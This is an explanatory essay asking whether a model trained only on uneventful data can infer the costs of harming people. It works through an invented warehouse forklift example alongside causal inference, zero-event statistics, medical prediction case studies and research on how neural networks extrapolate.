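# Can a model trained only on normal events infer the unseen costs of harming people?

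## The question and the argument behind it

A learned model is a computer system whose predictions or choices come from parameters fitted to data, not from hand-written rules. Such models predict how traffic will move, steer robots and answer questions in plain language. They also evaluate acts before anyone carries them out, such as a car pulling into a gap or a robot arm reaching past a person to get at a shelf. Their training data mostly record normal events, meaning events in which no one comes to serious harm. Can a model trained only on normal events infer the costs of a harmful act? A "cost" here is any bad consequence of an act that a good decision would count against it, whether or not anyone recorded it.

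According to one argument, a model trained only on normal events can't infer the unseen costs of harming people. The reasoning is that a model's judgements can only reflect what it has learned, so if its data never showed a person getting hurt, it has no reason to avoid hurting one. The argument is harder to assess than to state, partly because it treats different kinds of model and data as the same.

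### Models that predict and models that copy

Most learned models today are neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, these networks pass data through layers of connected processing units. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Nobody writes in a rule about pedestrians, so whatever the network learns about them comes from the examples and from the way training generalises between them.

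The training distribution is the kinds of situations and acts that the training examples contain, together with how often each occurs. A situation or act that appears rarely or never in the examples is out-of-distribution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early catalogue of the ways machine learning causes accidents, gives the example of a speech recogniser that is trained on clean recordings and does very badly on noisy ones, while remaining highly confident in its wrong answers. The same misplaced confidence matters more in a system that moves heavy objects.

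A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if a given act is taken. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as a conditional probability,

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $h_t$ is everything observed and done so far, $a_t$ is the candidate act and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A planner puts such predictions to use. It runs the world model on several candidate acts, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the act that scores best. Often it carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes again and replans, so that small errors don't pile up.

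An imitator makes no such comparison. It learns what the people or agents in its data did in each situation, and does the same. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated acts as probable as possible. A system can predict the future and still be an imitator, as Yu (2026) shows in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. Some robot controllers first generate a likely next scene and then choose the act that goes with it. Yu proves that, with ideal training on the same demonstrations, such a controller makes the same choices as plain behaviour cloning. A planner differs because it predicts what would happen under each of several acts, including acts that the demonstrators would not have chosen.

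### A forklift and a walkway

An invented warehouse example makes the question concrete enough to calculate with. Forklift drivers travel from the loading bay to the racks, with a pedestrian walkway in between. Driving straight across takes 10 seconds, and going round takes 14. The company has logged 1,000,000 trips, and no forklift has ever hit anyone. Drivers went straight across on the 900,000 trips when the walkway was empty and went round on the 100,000 when somebody was on it.

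The drivers had good reason to go round, because driving straight at an occupied walkway hits someone half the time. Suppose the company values an injury at 10,000 seconds, a crude measure that keeps everything in one unit. The expected loss from driving straight is then 10 seconds of driving plus half of 10,000, or 5,010 seconds.

| Walkway | Act | Trips in the log | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
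| Empty | Straight across | 900,000 | 10 seconds |
| Empty | Round | 0 | 14 seconds |
| Occupied | Straight across | 0 | 5,010 seconds |
| Occupied | Round | 100,000 | 14 seconds |

If the drivers had gone straight across every time, they would have saved only 4 seconds on one trip in ten, and about 50,000 trips would have ended with someone hurt.

Now suppose the company trains a planner on this log. When someone is on the walkway, the planner needs a figure for driving straight across, but the log contains no such trip. A model that imitates the drivers doesn't need that figure. The drivers went round on every logged trip with an occupied walkway, so the model does too, at least while its situations resemble the logged ones.

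### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A model judges an act by the consequences that it predicts for that act.
2. Its predictions come from what it learned in training.
3. Its training data hold no consequences of harmful acts.
4. So it has no reason against harmful acts.

The warehouse log contains only one time for driving straight across, 10 seconds, recorded when the walkway was empty. A planner that also uses this time when the walkway is occupied compares 10 seconds with 14 and drives at the pedestrian.

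The argument has no canonical statement, but parts of it appear in several places. An OpenAI employee who blogs as jbetker (2023) gives a strong version of step 2 in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After many training runs, he concluded that a model's behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else", because quite different architectures converged on the same outputs when he trained them for long enough on the same data. This is a practitioner's impression, and he gives no measurements. Even if he is right that the dataset matters most, it doesn't follow that a model can only repeat the cases in its data.

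For planners, the closest work to steps 2 to 4 is *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It argues that a world model trained on logs where risky moments almost always end safely comes to expect safe endings, so a dangerous path may look as safe to the planner as a cautious one. Its conclusion is narrower than step 4, because it concerns the data that driving researchers commonly use. It proposes adding videos of real accidents to fix the problem.

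Some writers on language models have made a related but weaker argument. In Aleph Alpha's *Alignment and emotions for humans and AI*, Jonas Andrulis (2022) objected to data filtering, which removes chosen kinds of text or images before training, arguing that a model that has never heard of Nazis won't know how to behave when the subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, reports a similar conjecture from other researchers that language models sometimes need to "understand" harmful behaviour to resist it. Neither claim amounts to step 4, because a model that handles an unfamiliar subject clumsily might still have some reason not to hurt people.

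Step 1 of the argument describes planners reasonably well but hardly describes imitators, which can avoid an act without predicting anything about it. This matters for the warehouse because the drivers' habit of going round is itself data. Work on inferring unstated limits from people's behaviour examines whether a model can work out the danger behind such a habit.

Step 2 can be read in two ways, and most of the disagreement is about which reading is meant and whether it is true. On the narrow reading, a model can only predict outcomes like those its data record for similar-looking acts. The conclusion would follow from this reading, but it is an empirical claim that could be false. On the wide reading, a model's predictions draw on everything in its data, including what it learned in other contexts about how heavy forklifts are and how easily people are injured. This is hard to deny, but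 the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model might infer the missing cost from such facts. Experiments that give driving models footage from just before real crashes provide evidence about the narrow reading, as do tests of whether robots and language models can combine facts they learned separately.

Step 3 is a claim about a particular dataset, so it can hold for one model and fail for another. It holds for the warehouse log but fails for a language model trained on ordinary text because, as Zhu points out, such text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. For language models, the interesting evidence comes from those whose developers removed harmful text from the training data.

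The remaining move, to step 4, needs the unstated premise that a cost missing from the data counts as zero. A planner could instead treat missing data as a reason for doubt and score the act worse for it. Research on cautious planning tests how well this works and what drawbacks it has. Conversely, a model might predict the injury correctly and still give it no weight.

### What "only normal events" can mean

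When people say a dataset shows "only normal events," they may mean any of three situations, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

In the simplest case, harmful acts never occur in the data. The warehouse log, for example, holds no trip on which a driver headed for an occupied walkway. Driving datasets come close to this. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on a world model for self-driving cars, reports that earlier driving models learned mostly from expert drivers and web videos, so they had few examples of non-expert driving or the collisions that follow from it. ReSim fills the gap with data from a simulator, where a car picks its steering and speed at random.

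A dataset can also contain dangerous moments that always end well. For example, the warehouse log might include another 1,000 trips in which a driver headed for an occupied walkway and braked just in time. Braking prevented the injuries, but a model that fails to separate the approach from the braking will learn that such approaches end harmlessly. The log would look much the same if trips that ended in injury were moved from the company's records to an insurer's file.

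Statisticians call this survivorship bias, an error that arises when data contain only the cases that ended well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* traces it in road data to the rarity of crashes, the risk of collecting them on purpose, and the skill of the recorded drivers and safety operators, who resolve most conflicts before they escalate. In one respect this is worse than having no examples, because data full of lucky escapes give the planner a wrong estimate instead of none.

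In the remaining case, which arises mostly in text, the data describe harmful acts but leave out their consequences. The warehouse's rulebook might forbid driving across an occupied walkway but give no reason. Nobody could tell from the rule alone whether the company is worried about scuffed paint or broken legs. Developers can also create this situation by filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering to reduce harmful content among the normal steps of preparing training data, and a filter might remove the acts, the consequences or both. If it removed accident reports but kept the safety manual, the model would read a great deal about forbidden acts and very little about injuries.

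### A wrong objective or poor data

If the planner does drive at the pedestrian, the cause could be either of two faults that Amodei and colleagues distinguished in 2016. In the first, the designer has specified the wrong objective, the formula that the system tries to maximise, so pursuing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. In the second, the objective is correct and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but this system has insufficient or badly chosen data, or too simple a model. Their example is a cleaning robot that has never met a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the designer can judge outcomes correctly but lacks the resources to do so often, so the system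 extrapolates badly from a few judgements.

The two faults need different repairs. If the company's score counts only driving time, the planner will go straight across even if its data include a thousand recorded injuries, because 10 is still less than 14. Somebody has to change the score. If the score already adds 10,000 seconds per injury, as in the warehouse above, the planner lacks only the prediction that an injury will happen. The argument about normal events concerns this second fault.

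Predicting an event and scoring it are harder to separate when the score is also learned from data. Under the general definition in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a world model may predict a safety cost along with the next observation. If such a model is trained on the warehouse log, every safety cost it sees is zero, so it has no example of the harmful event or of its cost. The Wisconsin researchers avoided the missing cost by writing their planner's collision penalty by hand. Their score multiplies credit for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance by a safety term, which shrinks when the world model predicts a crash. If the model predicts no crash, even a correct penalty has no effect. A crash alone therefore doesn't show whether the prediction or the penalty was wrong. Wang and colleagues warn against automatically blaming the predictions,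 because the fault may lie in the cost the planner assigned to them.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knew. A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it would, and is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A power-grid agent that burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. So has a forklift planner that drives at a pedestrian and predicts a clean 10-second trip. The paper leaves mistakes out of its plan on the grounds that ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and staged deployment, should make severe harm from them much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. That may be right for mistakes that show up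 in testing, but it is less reassuring when the test cases come from the same log as the training data, since neither will contain a forklift heading straight for an occupied walkway.

Better prediction would not solve the whole problem, though. Andrulis related the remaining difficulty to the philosophical gap between "is" and "ought", arguing that a world model can represent what is or might be the case but gives little help in deciding what to strive for. A planner could learn that half of such trips end in an injury and still take the shortcut if its score counted only seconds.

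## Why records of normal events do not settle the cost of a harmful act

A longer log would not fill the gap in the warehouse data, because the drivers will keep going round an occupied walkway. The other entries in the log don't fill it either.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the company doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the harmless world, people on the walkway always step aside when the forklift drives straight at them, and no one is injured. In the dangerous world, the forklift hits someone half the time it drives straight at people. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

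Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, starts from the odds that the company gave the two worlds beforehand. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the log in one world divided by its probability in the other. Write $s_i$ for the state of the walkway on trip $i$, $a_i$ for the driver's route and $y_i$ for the outcome. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{log}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{log}\mid\text{harmless})}=\prod_{i}\frac{P(s_i)\,P(a_i\mid s_i)\,P_{\text{dangerous}}(y_i\mid s_i,a_i)}{P(s_i)\,P(a_i\mid s_i)\,P_{\text{harmless}}(y_i\mid s_i,a_i)}=1.$$

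The walkway and route terms cancel. The outcome terms could differ only on a trip straight across an occupied walkway, and there are no such trips. So the ratio is exactly 1, after a million trips or a billion, and the company ends with the odds it started with. (This takes the drivers' routes as given, though their choices are evidence too.)

The decision therefore depends on the company's prior, its belief before it looked at the log. If the company gives the dangerous world probability $q$, driving straight at an occupied walkway has an expected cost of $10 + 5{,}000q$ seconds, against 14 for going round. The costs are equal when $q$ is 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Two planners can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake about the log. If $q$ starts at 1 in 100, the expected cost of driving straight is 60 seconds, so the planner goes round. If $q$ starts at 1 in 10,000,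 the expected cost is 10.5 seconds, so the planner drives at the pedestrian.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that the problem in the forklift example also arises for sequences of acts in general. Whenever there is some chance that people did not carry out a given sequence, different outcomes for that sequence can fit the recorded data perfectly.

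### What a million safe trips do establish

The log is still good evidence about the trips it contains. If each trip carries an injury risk $p$, the chance of $n$ trips without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without the event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in keyhole operations.

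The bound is about 3.3 injuries per million trips for the 900,000 trips straight over an empty walkway, and 30 per million for the 100,000 trips around an occupied one. There is no bound for driving straight at an occupied walkway, because $n$ is zero and $(1-p)^0$ equals 1 for every $p$.

Pooling all straight crossings easily hides this distinction. An analyst who treated this as another straight crossing, like the 900,000 that went well, would multiply 3.3 per million by 10,000 seconds and get an expected injury cost of about 0.03 seconds, instead of the true 5,000 seconds.

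Even when there have been some trials, if no events were recorded, the estimated risk depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% lowers that limit to 0.11%. Several standard priors for expressing ignorance also give widely different results here, although the choice among them often makes little difference with more ordinary data.

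This mattered for Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders after roughly 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate was zero, as observed, she certainly had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three limit instead put the probability at 1.8%, and using the prior that the three agreed on after consulting medical experts put it at 5.3%. The estimates varied this much even with 13,000 relevant trials, and the planner facing an occupied walkway has none.

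### The coverage condition

The property that the log lacks is coverage, which statisticians also call overlap or positivity. Every act that the planner might have to judge must have some chance of appearing in the data, in every situation where the planner might have to judge it:

$$P(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{for every act } a \text{ under consideration and every situation } s \text{ with } P(s) > 0.$$

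In the warehouse, $P(\text{straight} \mid \text{occupied}) = 0$, so the expected number of such trips is zero in a log of any length.

More data of the same kind helps when an act is rare, but not when it never happens. If drivers crossed an occupied walkway once in 10,000 times, the 100,000 occupied trips would include about ten crossings. In the dangerous world, the chance that all ten end well is 1 in 1,024, provided the drivers drove on and didn't brake at the last moment. Ten crossings without harm would therefore shift the odds about a thousandfold towards the harmless world. A longer log would shift them further, though collecting enough data may take a long time.

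Experimenters get coverage by assigning acts at random, but nobody will randomly assign forklifts to drive at pedestrians. The usual fallback is to judge a new way of acting from old logs, but those logs must also cover the acts being judged. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, warns that such evaluations can "fail catastrophically when models extrapolate beyond logged support".

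### Watching and intervening

Coverage is necessary, but it isn't always enough. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half the patients receive a treatment, half don't, and half of each group recover. Both acts are common in the data, and the records could mean that the treatment is useless. But they would look exactly the same if a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, and doctors never treated those patients. In that case, a hidden factor would be influencing both who gets the treatment and who recovers, and treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters.

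The error can also reverse the sign of an effect. In another of their examples, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everybody were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those patients and harms the rest.

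Bareinboim and colleagues place such examples in a framework that they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three layers of questions, about what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted differently. They represent the world by a structural causal model, which lists the mechanisms that produce each variable and gives probabilities for the background factors that feed into them. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the answers in a lower layer almost never settle every question in a higher one. If one drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

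Every causal model, without exception, has a counterpart that produces the same observations but different effects of acting. This matters to a planner that has to predict the effects of its actions from what it has observed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs such pairs of models for the step-by-step decision problems that robots and game-playing programs face.

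Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. Their corollary is that answering a question about the effects of an act takes some knowledge about acting, and that knowledge can come from outside the dataset. It might be a diagram of which variables influence which, or an experiment run elsewhere. Where people know the mechanism itself, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute what an act would do.

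So the theorem gives only half of what the argument about normal events needs. It supports the claim that the log alone cannot establish that driving at people is costly, but it also implies that the log alone cannot establish that doing so has no cost.

### How far the data narrow the answer

One can also ask which answers the data leave open and report the whole range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates a way of doing this that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. The average outcome if everybody did the act splits into two parts:

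$$E[y(t)] = E[y(t)\mid z=t]\,P(z=t) + E[y(t)\mid z\neq t]\,P(z\neq t).$$

Here $t$ is the act in question, $z$ is what a person actually did and $y(t)$ is the outcome the act would produce. The data supply everything except $E[y(t)\mid z\neq t]$, the average outcome the act would have had for those who didn't do it. If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, so must this unknown, and $E[y(t)]$, the average outcome if everyone did the act, lies in an interval of width $P(z\neq t)$.

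For the warehouse, let $y$ be 1 if someone gets hurt and 0 otherwise, and suppose every driver always went straight across. Drivers already did so on nine tenths of trips, without injury. On the remaining tenth, going straight across could have injured someone every time or never. The injury rate would therefore be between 0 and 0.1, and its true value is 0.05. If each injury counts as 10,000 seconds, the policy would average between 10 and 1,010 seconds a trip, compared with 10.4 for what the drivers do now. It might be slightly better than current practice or about a hundred times worse. For occupied walkways alone, the injury rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the records don't narrow it at all.

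Unlike the rule-of-three limit, this interval does not narrow as the log grows. Its upper end depends on the cap the company set on the cost of an injury. If outcomes have no limit, the method gives no bounds.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out a procedure for yes-or-no acts and outcomes that replaces each unknown with its logical extremes. Suppose the company uses it to compare "always straight" with "always round". Always going straight has an injury rate between 0 and 0.1. Always going round has one between 0 and 0.9, because nobody went round an empty walkway. On this evidence, going straight might be safer by 90 percentage points or more dangerous by 10. We need general knowledge about forklifts to rule out the possibility that always going round would hurt people nine times in ten.

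Assumptions can narrow the interval. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) separates the part of a policy that the data cover well from the part they don't. It bounds the second part by assuming that outcomes change no faster than a chosen rate as the act moves away from familiar ones. In simulations, intervals calculated as if the data covered the whole policy missed the true value more often the further the policy went outside the data, and this distance mattered more than sample size. Intervals based on the assumed rate did better, but they became less reliable when the rate was set too low, and much less reliable when it was far too low.

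This method is hard to apply to collisions. Suppose the log also recorded how far the nearest person stood from the forklift's path, and no recorded crossing had a person closer than 3 metres. If an analyst assumes that the injury rate climbs from zero at 3 metres by at most 0.1 per metre, the upper limit at zero distance is 0.3, which excludes the true rate of 0.5. Assuming 0.2 per metre gives a limit of 0.6, which includes it. The log can't be used to choose between these assumptions because the rate climbs only within the last 3 metres, where there are no records.

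### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from American medicine in the mid-1990s that closely resembles the warehouse. A large project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

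The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The model had learned the outcomes of asthmatics who were treated aggressively, but the project required predictions for asthmatics who were sent home. Having asthma corresponds to the occupied walkway, intensive care to going round, and sending the patient home to driving straight across.

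Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, training on 9,847 of its 14,199 patients and testing on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. Their new model was the most accurate of those they compared, and it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The test patients had been treated in the same hospitals, where patients with asthma received intensive care, so a model that linked asthma to lower risk predicted their deaths better than one that didn't.

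Anyone who knows what asthma does to the lungs will suspect the rule is wrong, and in a readable model they can delete it or reverse its sign. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody would see. For instance, because pregnant women also get prompt care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues found that the new readable model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspected the same cause.

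The asthma model shows that a learned model can treat a danger as protective when people have handled that danger well, but not that it must. The data didn't record the care each patient received, and the model had no medical knowledge to draw on. Either kind of information might have led it to a different answer.

### Accurate predictions and worse decisions

Using a medical prediction model to guide treatment could in principle fix the gap, since new decisions bring new data, but it can also make matters worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented but medically realistic cancer centre that has always given radiotherapy to its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, the centre begins to reserve the therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with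 slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. They die sooner, which improves the model's ability to separate short survivors from long ones, so a team monitoring this kind of accuracy would record a success.

The historical policy here was to treat everyone, so the records contained no untreated patients and coverage failed completely. The paper proves that harmful models with this property are not an isolated case. It also proves that a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because both can match only if deploying the model changed nothing.

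Retraining can reinforce the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital that has a machine for oxygenating blood outside the body and reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records estimates a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. Doctors withhold the machine and the patient dies, as do others like them. When the hospital retrains the model on these new records, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%. The new records come from the same restricted set of acts, but they make a doubtful estimate look certain. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials, and acknowledge that without such trials the predictions depend on strong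 assumptions about hidden factors.

Leaving the decision to a human doesn't remove the problem. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the software learned from patients who had hardly any treatment, heavy treatment may extend this patient's life, but if it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment available, comfort care is kinder. In one exact calculation, a rational doctor is wrong only about how much treatment past patients received. This leads the doctor to read a calibrated prediction as a sign that a helpful treatment does harm and to withhold the treatment, which halves the patient's expected outcome. Telling the doctor the true average dose is enough to reverse the choice.

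### When "no change" is the default

A planner needs a prediction for each act it considers, even where its data supply none, and in one family of systems the designers specify a default. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Planning Rules* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2004) describes a program that learns rules about the effects of acts from examples. A typical rule in its toy world of stacked blocks is that picking up a block succeeds 70% of the time, drops the block on the table 20% of the time and does nothing otherwise. The program relies on the frame assumption, by which anything that an act does not explicitly change stays the same. Almost all planning languages include this assumption, because without it a rule for picking up a block would also have to specify that the table stays where it is and the other blocks keep their colours.

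The assumption applies in two places. Within a rule, anything the listed outcome omits keeps its old value. If no rule covers a situation and act, the program predicts with probability 1 that nothing changes.

If this program is run on the warehouse log, it begins with very specific rules, so the rule for driving straight includes "the walkway is empty" among its conditions. It then searches for rules that fit the data well, with a penalty for long ones. Every straight crossing in the log was over an empty walkway, so dropping that condition shortens the rule without worsening its fit. Under the shortened rule, driving straight takes the forklift from the bay to the racks even when someone is on the walkway. The rule lists no change to any person, so the frame assumption leaves the pedestrian uninjured, and the planner takes the 10-second route.

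If the condition had remained, no rule would cover driving straight at an occupied walkway, so the program would predict that the forklift stays in the bay and the pedestrian stays unhurt. The planner would go round, but only because of the prediction that the forklift would not move on the direct route.

The same researchers soon softened the default in *Learning Planning Rules in Noisy Stochastic Worlds* (Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling, 2005). Every rule there, including the one for uncovered cases, has an extra "noise" outcome for events too rare or messy to describe, such as a tall stack toppling over. They considered it wrong to treat such events as impossible. This represents uncertainty better, but it wouldn't protect the pedestrian. A noise probability fitted to a million uneventful trips would be close to zero, and the noise outcome doesn't specify what happens, so a planner has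 no injury to assign a cost to.

Anyone can read the default in these rule learners' code. A neural world model also predicts some outcome when a forklift heads toward an occupied walkway, but nobody chose that prediction. It depends on how the network extrapolates from the trips in its training data, and testing the network shows what it predicts.

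## What a trained model predicts when the danger is new to it

When an input lies far from a neural network's training data, the output usually either continues the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line or drifts back towards an average guess, depending on the network. In the warehouse, both patterns lead the model to predict a better outcome for driving at a pedestrian than for going round.

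### Continuing the trend in a straight line

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a simple kind of network in which numbers pass through the layers in one direction, and each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces joined together, so it must follow a straight line far enough from the training data. They found that this happens almost as soon as the output leaves the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation every time.

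They also proved a version of this result for a two-layer network under idealised training, with infinitely many units and infinitely small adjustments. Start at the origin, where every input is zero, and move outwards in a direction $v$. At distance $t$ the network predicts $f(tv)$, and over a further step $h$ its slope approaches a constant:

$$\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}\;\to\;\beta_v \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

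The constant $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference between the slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Networks with other depths, widths and training settings behaved the same way in experiments.

Linear extrapolation predicts many physical dangers poorly. A forklift that loses 2 metres per second of speed every second needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$. If the log contains no speeds above 3 metres per second, the longest recorded braking distance is 2.25 metres, and at that speed the distance is rising by 1.5 metres for each extra metre per second. A network that continues this trend predicts 6.75 metres at 6 metres per second. The true distance is 9 metres, so the forklift travels 2.25 metres past the point where the planner expected it to stop.

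Even when the true relationship is linear, the training data may not vary enough for a model to learn it. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough examples that spread out in every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when they fixed one input at a constant value or restricted the examples to some directions. They relate this to misleading correlations, such as a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

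The warehouse log has the same flaw, because a person on the walkway and the longer route always occur together. Trips with both take 14 seconds and trips with neither take 10. A linear fit has to divide the extra 4 seconds between the pedestrian and the route, and nothing in the log favours one division over another. For driving straight at an occupied walkway, the fit predicts 10 seconds if it attributes all 4 to the route, 12 if it splits them evenly, and 14 if it attributes them all to the pedestrian. So it never predicts that the dangerous route is slower than the safe one, and in most cases it predicts that the dangerous route is faster, although that route's true expected cost is 5,010.

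### Drifting back to the average

Other networks retreat to a default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, examined networks whose inputs consist of many numbers, such as images and text. As the inputs grew less like the training data, the predictions tended to approach the best guess that a network could make without looking at the input at all:

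$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded answer for example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the training penalty for a wrong prediction. If the loss is the squared error, the best constant is the average of the recorded answers.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Some test inputs were natural variations, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, and others were images with added noise. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The better this model did, the closer the original network's predictions came to the best constant prediction.

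Kang and colleagues trace this behavior to the network's weights, which respond strongly to a limited set of patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the fixed terms that each layer adds whatever the input, and in a trained network these add up to roughly the best constant. Kang and colleagues confirmed each step in small image classifiers and proved related results for a simplified kind of network. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they say they don't yet know exactly when networks behave this way.

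A default of this kind can make a system cautious. In one of their experiments, a system sorted images into ten classes and scored 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. One version learned to predict the points for each choice. Any given class was right for a tenth of the images, so naming it scored an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points. As images became noisier, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, because declining was never the best answer in its training data.

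In the warehouse, the same method sets the default for each route to its average cost in the log, which is 10 seconds for driving straight and 14 for going round. The planner therefore drives straight when it faces a situation unlike anything in the log. The image system became cautious because its training data included a loss of 4 points for every wrong answer, and the forklift log contains no losses of that kind. The default would favour going round only if the average cost of driving straight exceeded 14 seconds. At 10,000 seconds per injury, this would take more than 360 injuries in the 900,000 straight trips.

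### When each pattern appears

Later work mostly clarifies when to expect each pattern. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the network's design. A classifier's output probabilities must sum to one, so they can't grow without limit, and many networks have layers that rescale their signals to keep them within bounds. Networks with these designs tend to predict the constant, particularly when the input has many dimensions. The paper argues that the constant is in some respect the more dangerous error, since a plausible middling number raises less suspicion than an extreme one. For example, a forecast of 10 or 12 seconds for driving at a pedestrian would look like any other trip time.

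Accuracy on familiar data does little to ensure accuracy on new data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine curve with a polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so with enough noise in the measurements, no test inside that range can tell them apart. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800. The paper avoids this problem by giving the network the sine and cosine of the input instead of the raw number. Every new input then falls on the same circle as the training examples, so the network no longer has to extrapolate. But someone has to know beforehand that the pattern repeats.

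Building in the right structure helps in other settings too. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, could find shortest paths and predict how objects move under gravity in cases unlike their training data if the design or the inputs already contained the nonlinear part of the calculation. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyze shortest paths more rigorously in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. In physics simulation, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026) reports that its own model, NOVA, made errors of 0.0029 on familiar starting conditions and 0.0046 on unfamiliar ones, while the errors of two networks that learned from data alone grew by orders of magnitude.

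More encouragingly, *Into the danger zone* (2026) reports that a growing number of studies find that trained networks often predict well much further from their data than the standard guarantees would suggest. The paper proves new guarantees for extremely smooth functions, but collisions fit that assumption badly. A forklift that passes 10 centimetres from someone's foot does no damage, while one that passes 10 centimetres closer breaks bones, so data from clear passes alone shows no gradual increase in harm that a network could learn from.

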